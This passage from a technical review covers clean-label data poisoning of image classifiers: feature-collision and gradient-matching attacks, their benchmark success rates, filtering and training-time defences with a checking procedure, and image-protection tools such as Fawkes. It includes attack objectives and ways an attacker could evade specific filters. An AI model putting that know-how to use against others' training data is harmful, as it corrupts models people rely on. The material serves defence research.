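With equal weights, the objective now reaches zero only when the target is at the poisons' average, which leaves room for error in every direction. The individual poisons can still be far from the target, so equal weights are not quite equivalent to the multi-network collision used by Zhu's team, although the team describes them as equivalent.

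To check that centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and his co-authors also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially on network designs the attacker had not used. The weights that Convex Polytope found were clearly uneven.

Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the search. In the test with five ships and 50 frogs, 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes instead of about 17 hours. Because dropout makes the new objective noisy, the team averaged each feature vector over three random versions of the surrogate, which raised the time to 88 minutes. This version beat Convex Polytope by an average of 7.4 percentage points with a frozen extractor and 26.75 points with full retraining. With a frozen extractor, it succeeded in 41% of trials across all 90 pairs of classes and 47% for frogs and ships, so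 the original pair was somewhat easier than average.

Adding poisons helped more than allowing larger pixel changes. In a shorter search, three poisons succeeded in 28% of trials, five in 42.5% and ten in 57.75%. With five poisons, raising the pixel limit beyond 5% of the range made little difference. Most failures occurred when the training set contained ordinary frogs close to the target. The new last layer then still classified the target as a frog, and often labelled some of the poisons "frog" as well. In the five-poison test, it labelled only 84% of the poisons "ship", while the convexity argument assumes that all of them get that label.

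Both polytope attacks succeed less often when the attacker knows less about the data. When the surrogates and the trainer's extractor shared no training pictures, each attack succeeded in only 20 to 25% of trials, and centring hardly helped.

Equal weights make it easy to target several photographs of one object, since the attacker can replace Φ(t) with the average of their feature vectors. This addresses a weakness of the 2018 attack, which usually failed if the target photograph was mirrored. Aghakhani's team used pictures of 14 cars on a turntable and tried to have them classified as frogs. With five views of a car as targets, and still only five poisons, the attack succeeded on 49.6% of the views it had not used, over 16 percentage points more than with a single view.

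*Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu) presents BlackCard, which combines feature matching with a deliberately mistrained surrogate. The attacker takes a public model for the same task and trains a copy of it to give the target the wrong label. He then searches for a picture that looks like the base image to people and that the copy labels with near certainty. On the original public model, the picture's features must be close to the target's and far from the base image's. The attacker needs to know only the trainer's task and class names. One poison succeeded in at least 98% of trials on five of six tasks, but in only 10.4% on CIFAR-10, and several poisons reached 100% on all six. However, the main target was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes, so the training set has no correctly labelled examples of it to counteract the poison. The method also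 works poorly when the surrogate is much more accurate than the trainer's model.

### Reaching models trained from scratch

If the trainer starts from random weights, the attacker has no extractor to match. MetaPoison and gradient matching still work because they influence how the weights change during training.

MetaPoison's poisons must work at any stage of training, so Huang and colleagues simulate training steps on 24 surrogates at different stages. Each surrogate restarts from new random weights after a set number of passes through the data. The attacker needs training data like the trainer's and considerable computing power instead of a fixed extractor. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on a graphics processor.

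The poisons also worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that concealed both the network design and the training procedure from Huang's team. With 0.5% of the pictures poisoned, the trained models gave the target the chosen wrong label in more than 15% of cases. The method can also use poisons from the target's own class. By altering other aeroplanes, the team stopped models from recognising a chosen aeroplane in 95% of trials, although this required poisoning 10% of the training set. Feature collision cannot use poisons from the target's class, because its poisons must already have the label that the attacker wants for the target.

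Gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced, is much cheaper. If the attacker could add the target to the training set with the wrong label, it would pull the network's weights in a certain direction. He can't do that, so he alters correctly labelled pictures until their combined pull has nearly the same direction:

minimise over the pixel changes: 1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖‖gₚ‖)

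Here gₜ is the gradient, with respect to the network's weights, of the training loss for the target with the wrong label, and gₚ is the sum of the corresponding gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. A training step of size α on the poisons moves the weights by −αgₚ, which changes the target's loss by about −α(gₜ · gₚ). If the two gradients point in similar directions, this loss falls, so training on the poisons also teaches the network the wrong label for the target.

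A poison that collides with the target produces the same gradient in the last layer as the mislabelled target would, because an image's gradient in that layer depends only on its feature vector and its label. Gradient matching extends this match from the last layer to all the layers, which is why it can still work when the earlier ones change.

The attacker needs a trained network, preferably of the same design as the trainer's, but not the rest of the training set. Geiping and his co-authors estimate that the attack takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data, compared with nearly 8,900 passes for MetaPoison. The match is exact for only one set of weights, and the attack relies on it holding approximately as the weights change throughout the trainer's run. To make this more likely, the search randomly shifts, crops and mirrors the poisons, as a trainer would, and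 starts several times from different random changes. The method succeeded against a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet, with 0.1% of the pictures altered by at most 8 levels out of 255.

*First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Zheng and Li) describes another way to steer training, which takes about half as long as MetaPoison on larger networks. Its poisons succeeded in 98% of runs against the network design used to compute them and in 75 to 88% against other designs. However, the tests used only three different targets per design, and the poisons contained a 10% overlay of the target.

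### The same attacks under shared conditions

The rates so far can't be used to rank the attacks, because they come from tests with different networks, pixel limits and numbers of poisons. Schwarzschild's team built a benchmark that gives every method the same randomly chosen targets and base images, one surrogate, and a pixel limit of 8 levels out of 255. Trainers use ordinary data augmentation. In the frozen test, the extractor was trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and the trainer fits a last layer to 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. The from-scratch test uses all 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned. A second version of the benchmark uses TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and allows 250 poisons.

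| | Collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, re-created | 92% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, frozen, known extractor | 22% | 33% | 85% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, frozen, unseen extractors | 7% | 7% | 8.5% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.3% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| TinyImageNet, frozen, known extractor | 49% | 14% | 100% | not tested |
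| TinyImageNet, frozen, unseen extractors | 2% | 1% | 10.5% | not tested |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% | 32% |

The results on unseen extractors are close to what would happen without an attack. Clean CIFAR-10 classifiers built on those extractors mislabel about 23% of test pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, any particular wrong label would appear 2 or 3% of the time, and a success rate of 7% is only 4 or 5 points higher. Most entries come from 100 trials, but the last row comes from only 25. Its 44% and 32% are 11 and 8 successes, too few to show that Bullseye Polytope beats gradient matching.

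Knowing the network's design is not enough either. When Aghakhani's team reused the benchmark's poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights from the surrogate's, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 10%. Poisons made with one surrogate therefore suit that surrogate's weights, not the design in general. A real attacker could use several surrogates, so trainers may have less protection than the benchmark suggests. A trainer who freezes a well-known public extractor has even less, because the attacker can download the same one, and the rates of 85% and 100% then apply.

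To find out why the original success rates were higher, Schwarzschild and his co-authors changed one condition at a time. Data augmentation alone cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 88% to 19% and feature collision's by almost half. Changing the network reduced both to below 20%. Limiting pixel changes to 8 levels weakened every attack they tested. The original Convex Polytope tests had allowed about 25 levels, and the 2018 attack had no hard limit. Separating the pretraining data from the later training data lowered feature collision's rate to 16% but raised Convex Polytope's to 100%, so a more realistic test isn't always harder for the attacker.

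Stating the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set, as is usual, can also mislead. When the team enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures and kept 1% of them poisoned, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while collision's rose from 46% to 78%. Which attack did better therefore depended on the size of the training set. The number of poisons matters as well. On the frozen benchmark with a known extractor, collision succeeded in 23% of trials with 50 poisons and 93% with 250.

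Whether an attacker can place that many depends on how the trainer collects data. In a set with ten equal classes, 1% of all pictures is 10% of the class that contains the poisons. When Schwarzschild's team searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results for each. An attacker can also buy expired internet domains that a collection links to. *SAGE* cites research showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million web images.

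The choice of targets also affects the rates, but it did not inflate these. Collision succeeded in 80% of trials with the original aeroplanes and frogs, compared with 92% for random pairs of classes, and Convex Polytope showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Xu and colleagues estimate how difficult an attack would be for a particular image and wrong label without running it. They compute the gradient that would train a clean model to assign that label to the image, then measure how large a single step along it must be before the model does so. A small step indicates a vulnerable image, and the calculation requires only the model's weights.

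The benchmark's figures are from 2021 and cover small images and networks that are now old. Researchers still use its attacks as test cases, and *SAGE* (2026) includes collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Xu's team also takes its attacks from the benchmark, but gives the attacker full knowledge of the trainer's network, because surrogates severely weaken the attacks and the team wants to measure the greatest threat. Neither study updates the success rates for unknown networks, so the 2021 figures are weak evidence of how well poisons would transfer between the large pretrained extractors in use today.

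## Finding colliding images in a training set

A colliding image's label fits its pixels but not its neighbours in feature space. For example, a picture labelled "frog" may have a feature vector surrounded by those of aeroplanes. An attacker can't easily remove this mismatch, and someone cleaning a dataset can look for it without knowing which image the attacker wants misclassified. The mismatch appears only with an extractor on which the images collide, so a developer who plans to freeze an extractor should compute the features with that same one. A poison that doesn't collide on that extractor is unlikely to do much harm to a classifier that uses it.

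### Why looking at the pictures is not enough

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how well people spot poisons. Three inspectors worked on each of 16 attacks, 48 in total, hired from three data-labelling companies. Each checked 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisons when the attacker had changed only the labels, but missed over 86% when the attacker had changed only the pictures. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. At those rates, an inspector finds about 14 of the 100 altered pictures and wrongly flags 82 clean ones, which is little better than picking pictures at random.

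The 86% comes from five attacks that plant a hidden trigger, and the 2018 collision attack was not among them. One of the five, Hidden Trigger, is closely related to it. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), Hidden Trigger aligns the features of correctly labelled pictures with those of pictures that carry the trigger. Collisions that use a faint overlay of the target may be easier to see than these five attacks. The pictures were also only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng's team left the effect of resolution to later work. Still, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also considers collision poisons far harder to detect than mislabelled images, and recommends auditing feature vectors instead of labels.

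### Deep k-NN: a vote among neighbours

The most direct test for the mismatch comes from Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. It has four steps:

1. Compute the feature vector Φ(x) of every training image.
2. For each image, find the k images whose vectors are closest in straight-line distance.
3. Find the most common label among those k neighbours.
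4. Remove the image if its own label is a different one.

Suppose a training set contains 50 aeroplanes, 50 ordinary frogs and several other classes. An attacker adds three poisoned frogs that collide with an aeroplane. The table shows the vote on one of the poisons, assuming its nearest neighbours are the other two poisons, then the aeroplanes, then the ordinary frogs.

| k | Votes for "frog" | Votes for "aeroplane" | Result |
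|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Kept |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | Removed |
| 50 | 2 | 48 | Removed |
| 110 | 52 | 50 | Kept |

With k at 3, the poisons can form a majority in each other's neighbourhoods, so the filter keeps them. Once k is more than twice the number of poisons, they can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. With k at 110, the neighbourhood includes every image in both classes, so the larger class wins the vote. The filter could then remove an ordinary aeroplane by mistake because its class loses by 49 votes to 53.

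The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and his co-authors looked for a way to choose k based on class size. In a test with 50 images per class and five poisons, the defence worked on all eight networks once k exceeded 50. Test accuracy fell slightly when k passed 100 and sharply when it passed 200. They recommend a k between one and two times the number of images in the largest class.

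If the attacker's target belongs to a class with only a few images, there may not be enough of them to outvote the poisons. In the same test, the defence weakened when the target's class had less than 70% as many images as the others. Copying the images of each small class until all classes were the same size, and then running the vote, restored nearly perfect protection at every degree of imbalance tested.

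In 16 trials of the 2018 attack with 50 poisons each, the vote removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded in either test. However, the defender's extractor in the collision test had been trained only on clean data, which favoured the defence.

Later tests against Bullseye Polytope, which only needs the average of the poisons to match the target, gave worse results. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) found that 75% of attacks still succeeded after the vote. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) found that 25% did, although the filter had removed 431 of the 500 poisons. But the second test used a k of 500 in a dataset with 5,000 images per class. With 500 poisons,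 k should have been above 1,000 by Peri's reasoning and at least 5,000 by his recommendation, so the test probably understates how well the method can work.

### EPIC: dropping isolated examples

EPIC, introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), instead uses the gradient of each training image to find poisons. A successful poison labeled "frog" has a gradient close to the one the target would have under that label, and therefore unlike those of ordinary frog images. The team found that successful poisons end up isolated from each other as well as from their class, because each starts from a different base image and approaches the target's gradient along its own path.

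The method trains the network normally for a few passes and then picks a set S of central examples in each class, choosing them to minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖, with j in S

where gᵢ is the gradient of image i. Each image contributes its distance to the nearest central example. An image far from all the others adds a lot to the total unless it is in S itself, so isolated images tend to be chosen. EPIC assigns every image to its nearest central example, drops any central example that attracts no other image, and repeats the procedure at intervals during training. To save time, it uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input.

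In the team's tests with a frozen extractor, EPIC cut the success rate of simple collision from 40% to 0% and that of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1%, with no loss of accuracy. When they trained networks from scratch, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but it also lowered accuracy from about 95% to 90%. The approach's weakness is that unusual clean images are also isolated.

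### Meta-Sift: choosing a small clean subset

Zeng and his co-authors built Meta-Sift for a narrower job, finding the clean reference images that many defences need. Even slight contamination of the reference set can ruin a defence. One detector caught 99.95% of poisons when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but 3.11% when one of them was a poison.

Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It searches for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, and a small second network learns to set these weights from the errors. Several such models then score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image. Meta-Sift averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring images in each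 class.

The method selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under each of the 12 attacks tested, including the 2018 collision attack, and none of the selected images were poisoned. It can reliably supply about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference set but usually too little to train a good model. Most of the images it leaves out are also clean, so a low score is weak evidence of poisoning.

### SAGE: comparing images with known poisons

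*SAGE*, which Han and co-authors published in 2026, assumes that the defender has already confirmed a few poisons. Its extractor, trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, turns each image into 256 numbers. For each image in the suspect dataset, the method computes s, the cosine of the angle between its feature vector and that of each verified image. It then estimates the probability of poisoning as

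p = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

where j runs over the verified images, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The number τ, learned in advance, controls how much the closest matches dominate. The method removes an image if p is at least 0.5.

In the main tests, the defender had 20 verified clean images, two from each of the ten classes, and two verified poisons. If τ is 10, for example, an image with a similarity of 0.5 to all 22 has a p of 2/22, or 0.09, and the method keeps it. If its similarity to the two poisons is 0.9 instead, their combined weight is about 16,200 against 3,000 for the clean images, so p is 0.85 and the method removes the image. With this τ, the method removes an image only if it is at least about 0.23 more similar to the poisons than to the clean images.

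SAGE looks for whatever the poisons have in common, rather than for a collision between the poison and its target. It does this even on an extractor that the attacker didn't use. It fits nothing to the 22 images, so it doesn't overfit them. Training the extractor takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

The difficulty is finding the first two poisons. The verified clean images also have to cover every class. When the team drew these clean images at random, they needed about five poisons to find a similar share of the remaining ones, and the method removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. They did not test what happens if a poison is wrongly marked clean.

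### Success rate, accuracy and images discarded

*SAGE* compared the four filters on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and 20 trials per setting. For Deep k-NN, k was the class size. The attacker knew the pretrained extractor and could change each pixel value by up to 8, 16 or 22 levels out of 255. The table lists results in that order, and its last three columns are for simple collision.

| Defence | Simple collision succeeds | Bullseye Polytope succeeds | Images removed | Poisons among them | Clean accuracy |
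|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 / 25 / 35% | 100 / 100 / 95% | 0 | 0 | 94.6% |
| SAGE | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 995 / 769 / 831 | 490 / 497 / 496 | 92.6 / 93.9 / 94.3% |
| EPIC | 0 / 0 / 0% | 10 / 15 / 0% | 9,192 / 9,190 / 9,196 | 388 / 454 / 374 | 94.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 0 / 10 / 10% | 20 / 0 / 10% | 221 / 273 / 303 | 34 / 85 / 115 | 93.9 / 94.3 / 94.8% |
| Meta-Sift | 15 / 25 / 35% | 25 / 35 / 40% | 1,000 | 37 / 42 / 30 | 92.3 / 92.6 / 92.6% |

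SAGE and EPIC both stop every simple collision, but EPIC discards more than 18% of the dataset, while SAGE loses between 272 and 506 clean images. EPIC still gives higher accuracy, probably because fitting a classifier on a pretrained extractor doesn't take many images. The loss would matter more to a developer who also collected the data for another purpose or who needs its rare cases. A defence can't be judged only by the number of images it removes, since Meta-Sift discards 1,000 images without making simple collision any less successful. However, Meta-Sift was used here to discard its lowest-scoring images, which its designers did not intend.

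The number of poisons found can also be misleading. Deep k-NN finds only 34 of 500 at the smallest pixel limit, yet none of the attacks succeeds. Most poisons at that limit probably never get close to the target, so the vote doesn't flag them and they do little damage.

With 20 trials, each successful attack adds five percentage points to the success rate. If none of the 20 succeed, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. At the smallest limit, simple collision succeeded only three times without a defence, so its fall to zero is weak evidence that the defence works. Bullseye Polytope's fall from 20 successes to none is much stronger evidence.

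The results for networks trained from scratch are harder to interpret. SAGE cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75–100% to 0–5%. EPIC cut it to 5–10% after discarding about 19,400 to 20,200 images, including fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. But accuracy also fell by about five points with Deep k-NN, which removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images, too few to plausibly explain the drop. The defended networks may have been trained differently in some other way, which could also explain part of the fall in attack success.

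On TinyImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. EPIC discarded about 40,000 of the 100,000 images and left the success rate at 30%, whereas Yang's team had reported that EPIC reduced it from 40% to 0%. Their test had only ten trials, so both sets of figures are uncertain.

### Defences that work during training

A trainer can also leave the poisons in the dataset and try to make them harmless. One option is adversarial training, which alters each image to increase the current network's error as much as possible.

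Geiping and his co-authors adapted this idea to poisoning. Their method, adversarial poisoning, splits each batch of training images in two. It treats one part as temporary targets and turns the other into poisons against them, using five steps of a known attack on the current network. The network then trains on both parts with correct labels. The team tested it on Bullseye Polytope, retraining only the last layer, with 500 poisons and a limit of 16 levels:

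| Training method | Attack succeeds | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Random noise added to images | 90% | 90.5% | 9 minutes |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 8 levels | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Adversarial poisoning, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Adversarial poisoning, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

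Adversarial poisoning gives similar protection to adversarial training and loses much less accuracy, but only when most of each batch consists of poisons. It also protects against attacks it wasn't trained on. When the team used gradient matching to make the practice poisons, both Bullseye Polytope and the 2018 attack failed in all 20 trials. Much of the protection stays in the extractor. When only the extractor had been trained this way and the last layer was retrained normally, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials. A publisher of pretrained models could therefore train an extractor this way once for many users.

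Adversarial training has to be strong to work. When Hong's team limited the training changes to 4 levels, accuracy stayed at 90.3% but 96% of Bullseye attacks succeeded.

Heavy augmentation takes less computation. Mixup blends pairs of training images, cutout covers part of an image with a grey square, and CutMix pastes in a patch from another image. Geiping and colleagues show that these are simple forms of adversarial poisoning. Mixup, for instance, is equivalent to using a faint overlay of the target as the practice attack. They tested CutMix only against visible trigger patches, so it is unclear how well it works against collisions. For one patch, it cut the success rate from 80% to 26% with almost no added time or loss of accuracy. Random noise alone is not enough, as the 90% in the table shows. A more careful version, "friendly noise", adds noise chosen in advance to affect the network's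 accuracy as little as possible. In Hong's tests it reduced Bullseye Polytope's success to 10%, with accuracy at 90.2%.

Hong and colleagues clean the images before training by adding random noise to each one and then removing it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise masks the attacker's faint pattern, and the model isn't trained to restore it. With a mild noise level of 0.1, one pass over CIFAR-10 cut the success rate of pixel-limited collisions from 69% to 0% and of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0%. Accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points.

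The method can also come with a mathematical guarantee. The defender repeats the whole process many times with fresh noise, trains a new network each time, and lets the networks vote on a test image. If a share p of them, above one half, agrees on a label, the vote can't change as long as the attacker's total change to the training set is smaller than

r = σ · z(p)

where σ is the noise level and z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58. The guarantee holds with high probability, since the defender can only estimate p from a sample of networks.

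That limit is very small, since changing all 3,072 values of one CIFAR-10 picture by 16 levels already amounts to 3.48, and the limit applies to all the poisons together. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attacks that the method stopped in practice. It also takes a lot of computation. The team trained 10,000 networks at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on a graphics processor.

Denoising has other limits. For networks trained from scratch, the mildest noise level cut gradient matching's success rate from 65% to 9% but also lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 86.5%. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at that level. In *ECLIPSE*, which concerns poisons that lower overall accuracy, Wang et al. (2024) also object that such methods need a diffusion model trained on many clean images. Hong's team used a ready-made model, but a hospital with unusual scans may not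 find one that suits its data.

### If the attacker knows the defence

Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade a filter based on any measure of abnormality by adding that measure to the attack's objective, so that the poisons look normal. To defeat Deep k-NN, the attacker could keep each poison close enough to its own class to win the vote, and rely on the poisons' combined effect. Filling the neighbourhood with poisons instead is harder if k is as large as a class, since the attacker would need thousands of them in CIFAR-10.

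To evade EPIC, an attacker needs poisons whose gradients stay close together throughout training. Yang's team argues that this would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but did not test it. They also leave open whether cleverly chosen base images would be enough.

SAGE's attacker doesn't know which images the defender will verify and may not have the extractor. He could still make the poisons as different from each other as possible, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. Han and his co-authors consider this the more basic threat and have not tested it either.

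Zeng's team tested Meta-Sift against an attacker with full knowledge, who altered the poisons to score higher. The 1,000 selected images stayed clean, but the tests used label-flipping and trigger attacks instead of collisions. Geiping's evidence is the most relevant to collisions. In the tests where only the last layer was retrained, the attacker knew the defended network exactly, including its weights, but simple collision and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in no more than 15% of trials.

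### A short checking procedure

The studies above tested most of these steps separately. The denoising check in step 3 is an inference from how the attacks work.

1. Compute feature vectors with the extractor that the final model will use. Even out the class sizes by copying images, and run Deep k-NN with k between one and two times the class size. Set the flagged images aside without deleting them.
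2. Sort the flagged images by class and by position in feature space. Honest labelling mistakes should be scattered, whereas poisons aimed at one target should gather around one place.
3. Denoise the flagged images and compute their features again. A poison should move back towards the class on its label, while a mislabelled picture should stay where it is. In the *SAGE* comparison, 15 to 38% of the images that Deep k-NN flagged under simple collision were poisons, so checking a dozen or so may turn up the first two.
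4. With at least two confirmed poisons and two verified clean images per class, run SAGE on the whole dataset.
5. If no poisons turn up but the source is untrusted, denoise the whole dataset once at a low noise level before training. Consider adversarial poisoning if every layer will be retrained.
6. Plant collisions with known targets in a copy of the dataset and repeat the procedure. The real target is unknown, so this is the only way to measure a success rate. Record it together with clean accuracy and the number of images removed from each class.

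Several signs suggest that the cleaning has failed:

- The planted collisions still change their targets' labels.
- The filter removes more than a few percent of the data, or takes most of it from one class that has no confirmed poisons.
- A modest change in k produces a very different list of flagged images.
- Accuracy falls by more than it does after removing the same number of images at random.
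- Models trained on the cleaned data still give a particular image a confident wrong label, while a model trained on data from another source gets it right. That image may be the attacker's target, and its nearest neighbours in feature space are the first place to look for the remaining poisons.

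## Choosing a target, or a method that needs none

To protect images with feature collision, an owner needs the images, an extractor for computing the changes, and at least one target picture to imitate. The target can be hard to choose. Someone protecting her own face can use a stranger's photograph, but someone with a folder of unsorted holiday pictures has to decide what a beach or a dog should resemble. Some protections avoid this choice by using no target, but most of them need something else, usually the labels that the trainer will use.

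### Three families of protection

In their 2026 survey, the source of the general objective given earlier, Zhang and colleagues sort protections into three families by what the owner computes.

Error-based methods work with the training error L, which measures how badly a classifier's answer fits an image's label. Some of them raise this error. Error-minimising noise lowers it:

minimise over δ and θ: Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ B

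Here f_θ is a surrogate classifier with weights θ, and yᵢ is the label of image i. The owner alternates between training the surrogate and adjusting the images until the noise alone is almost enough to predict the label. A network trained on these images can reach a low error by relying on the noise. It then learns little about what the pictures show and fails on unaltered images.

Distribution-based methods have a similar effect but use fixed patterns, called shortcuts, which the owner makes without gradients or a surrogate model. One-Pixel Shortcut alters a few chosen pixels, and CUDA blurs the pictures with a different filter for each class.

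Representation-based methods change the feature vector, either by pulling it towards a target t or by pushing it away from where it started:

pull: minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t))

push: maximise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x))

Feature collision pulls an image's features toward those of a target. Pushing the features away from their original values, which the survey calls feature dissimilarization, needs only the image and a feature extractor. Both methods keep the perturbation within the usual limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

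### What "not label-free" means

A method is label-free if it needs neither class labels for the owner's data nor a chosen target class. Zhang and his co-authors write that pushing can be label-free but collision is not, because the owner has to specify a target class or domain and know roughly what category her own pictures belong to. Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others.

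The target sample is easy to get. It can come from any source that raises no privacy or copyright concerns, and one picture is enough to start.

Knowing an image's rough category matters because the target has to come from a different one. If the owner of a cat photograph picks another cat, even a perfect collision leaves the picture among the cats. She can avoid this without a label by measuring how far the target's feature vector is from her picture's. For Fawkes, the face-protection system, Shan and colleagues suggest that a user run the extractor on other people's online photographs and check that their feature vectors are far from her own. A program could do the same for a mixed folder by trying a hundred candidate targets for each picture and keeping a distant one.

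However, that program might also move one photograph of the dog towards a teapot and the next towards a lorry, and the changes would then no longer teach a model one consistent mistake. The owner therefore benefits from knowing which pictures belong together, even if she has no name for the group. Alice already knows this, because all her pictures show Alice.

Collision doesn't require knowledge of the trainer's label set, so Alice doesn't need to know whether a company's model will distinguish a thousand people or a million. Error-minimising noise depends much more on this knowledge, because the label yᵢ appears in its objective. If the owner computes noise that predicts "cat" or "dog" and the trainer sorts the same pictures into "indoors" and "outdoors", the noise no longer predicts the label.

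Calling collision "not label-free" is therefore accurate only in a weak sense. The distinction hardly applies to generators, which learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Zhang's team enter a dash for Glaze and Nightshade in the label-free column of the survey's table of methods.

### A direction for the search

Pushing has a difficulty at the very first step. Before the image changes, its distance from the original is zero, which is the smallest value a distance can have. The gradient of the squared distance is zero there too:

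∇‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖² = 2Jᵀ(Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)) = 0 at δ = 0

where J holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel value. A search that follows the gradient never leaves this point, so the owner has to begin with a small random change. With a target, the difference Φ(x + δ) − Φ(t) is large from the start, and the search has a direction at once.

The earlier example of a single linear feature, with 3,072 pixel values each weighted 0.1, shows the effect. If the owner first moves every value up or down by 0.01 at random, the feature typically shifts by about 0.055, and it is as likely to fall as to rise. With a step size λ of 0.01, each round of pushing multiplies that shift by about 1.6, so the feature needs eleven rounds to move 10 units. Pulling covered 94% of the same distance in three rounds. The delay hardly matters in practice, especially with the many optimisers that use only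 the sign of the gradient and so take full-sized steps after the random start. The direction matters more, because in this example chance alone decides whether a photograph's feature ends up 10 units higher or lower.

Ideally, Fawkes would push the features in Alice's published photographs as far as possible from her real ones. It instead pulls them toward a stranger's features, for two reasons. First, the feature space is complex, and having a target makes it quick to find a small pixel change with a large effect. Second, pushing without a target can produce extreme feature vectors that no real face would have, and a tracker (the paper's term for whoever trains the unwanted model) could detect these as anomalies. A vector close to a stranger's stays within the range of ordinary faces. The next section describes how Fawkes chooses the stranger.

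### Why several photographs should move together

A target also coordinates the changes to different photographs. Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, and four photographs of Alice all have the feature vector (4, 0). The owner can move each vector by 8 units.

| | Pushed left, right, up and down | All pulled to (−4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| New positions | (−4, 0), (12, 0), (4, 8), (4, −8) | (−4, 0) four times |
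| Their average | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) |
| Distance from a new, unaltered photograph at (4, 0) | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the trainer represents each person by an average, and Bob's average is at (6, 3), 3.6 units from the new photograph. The model still recognises Alice perfectly after the pushes, even though they moved each of her published photographs as far as the budget allowed, but it misidentifies her as Bob after the pulls.

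A linear last layer leads to the same result. By the argument behind Convex Polytope, a linear classifier that labels all four scattered photographs "Alice" must also label their average "Alice", and her real photographs lie at that average.

The example assumes that the pushes are uncoordinated and that the trainer averages, or does something equivalent. If the owner gave every photograph the same first step, the pushes might stay together and act like a pull. If the trainer compared a new photograph with each stored one and chose the closest, scattering would work just as well as pulling, because all four of Alice's pictures would be 8 units away and a photograph of Bob at (6, 3) would be closer. The pushes also cancel less exactly in a real feature space. Four pushes in random directions among thousands of dimensions would leave the average about 4 units from where it started, and a hundred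 would leave it about 0.8 units away. An owner with many photographs therefore has more to gain from a common target than an owner with four.

A result from classifiers supports the idea that consistent movement towards another class misleads training. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) showed that pictures altered to fool a trained network could not be used to train a classifier for natural images if they kept their original labels, but became useful when relabelled with the class the network had mistaken them for. The altered pictures evidently contain usable information about the other class, and a network trained on them under the original labels learns the wrong association.

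### Entangled features and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a hard test for these protections because it trains the network to ignore small changes. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a consensus that altered training images do almost no harm if the limit on the trainer's adversarial changes is at least as large as the limit on the owner's changes. The paper challenges this with a method called EntF (entangled features). With both limits at 8 levels out of 255, EntF lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times as much as earlier methods. Discarding 83% of the training data would lower accuracy by about the same amount.

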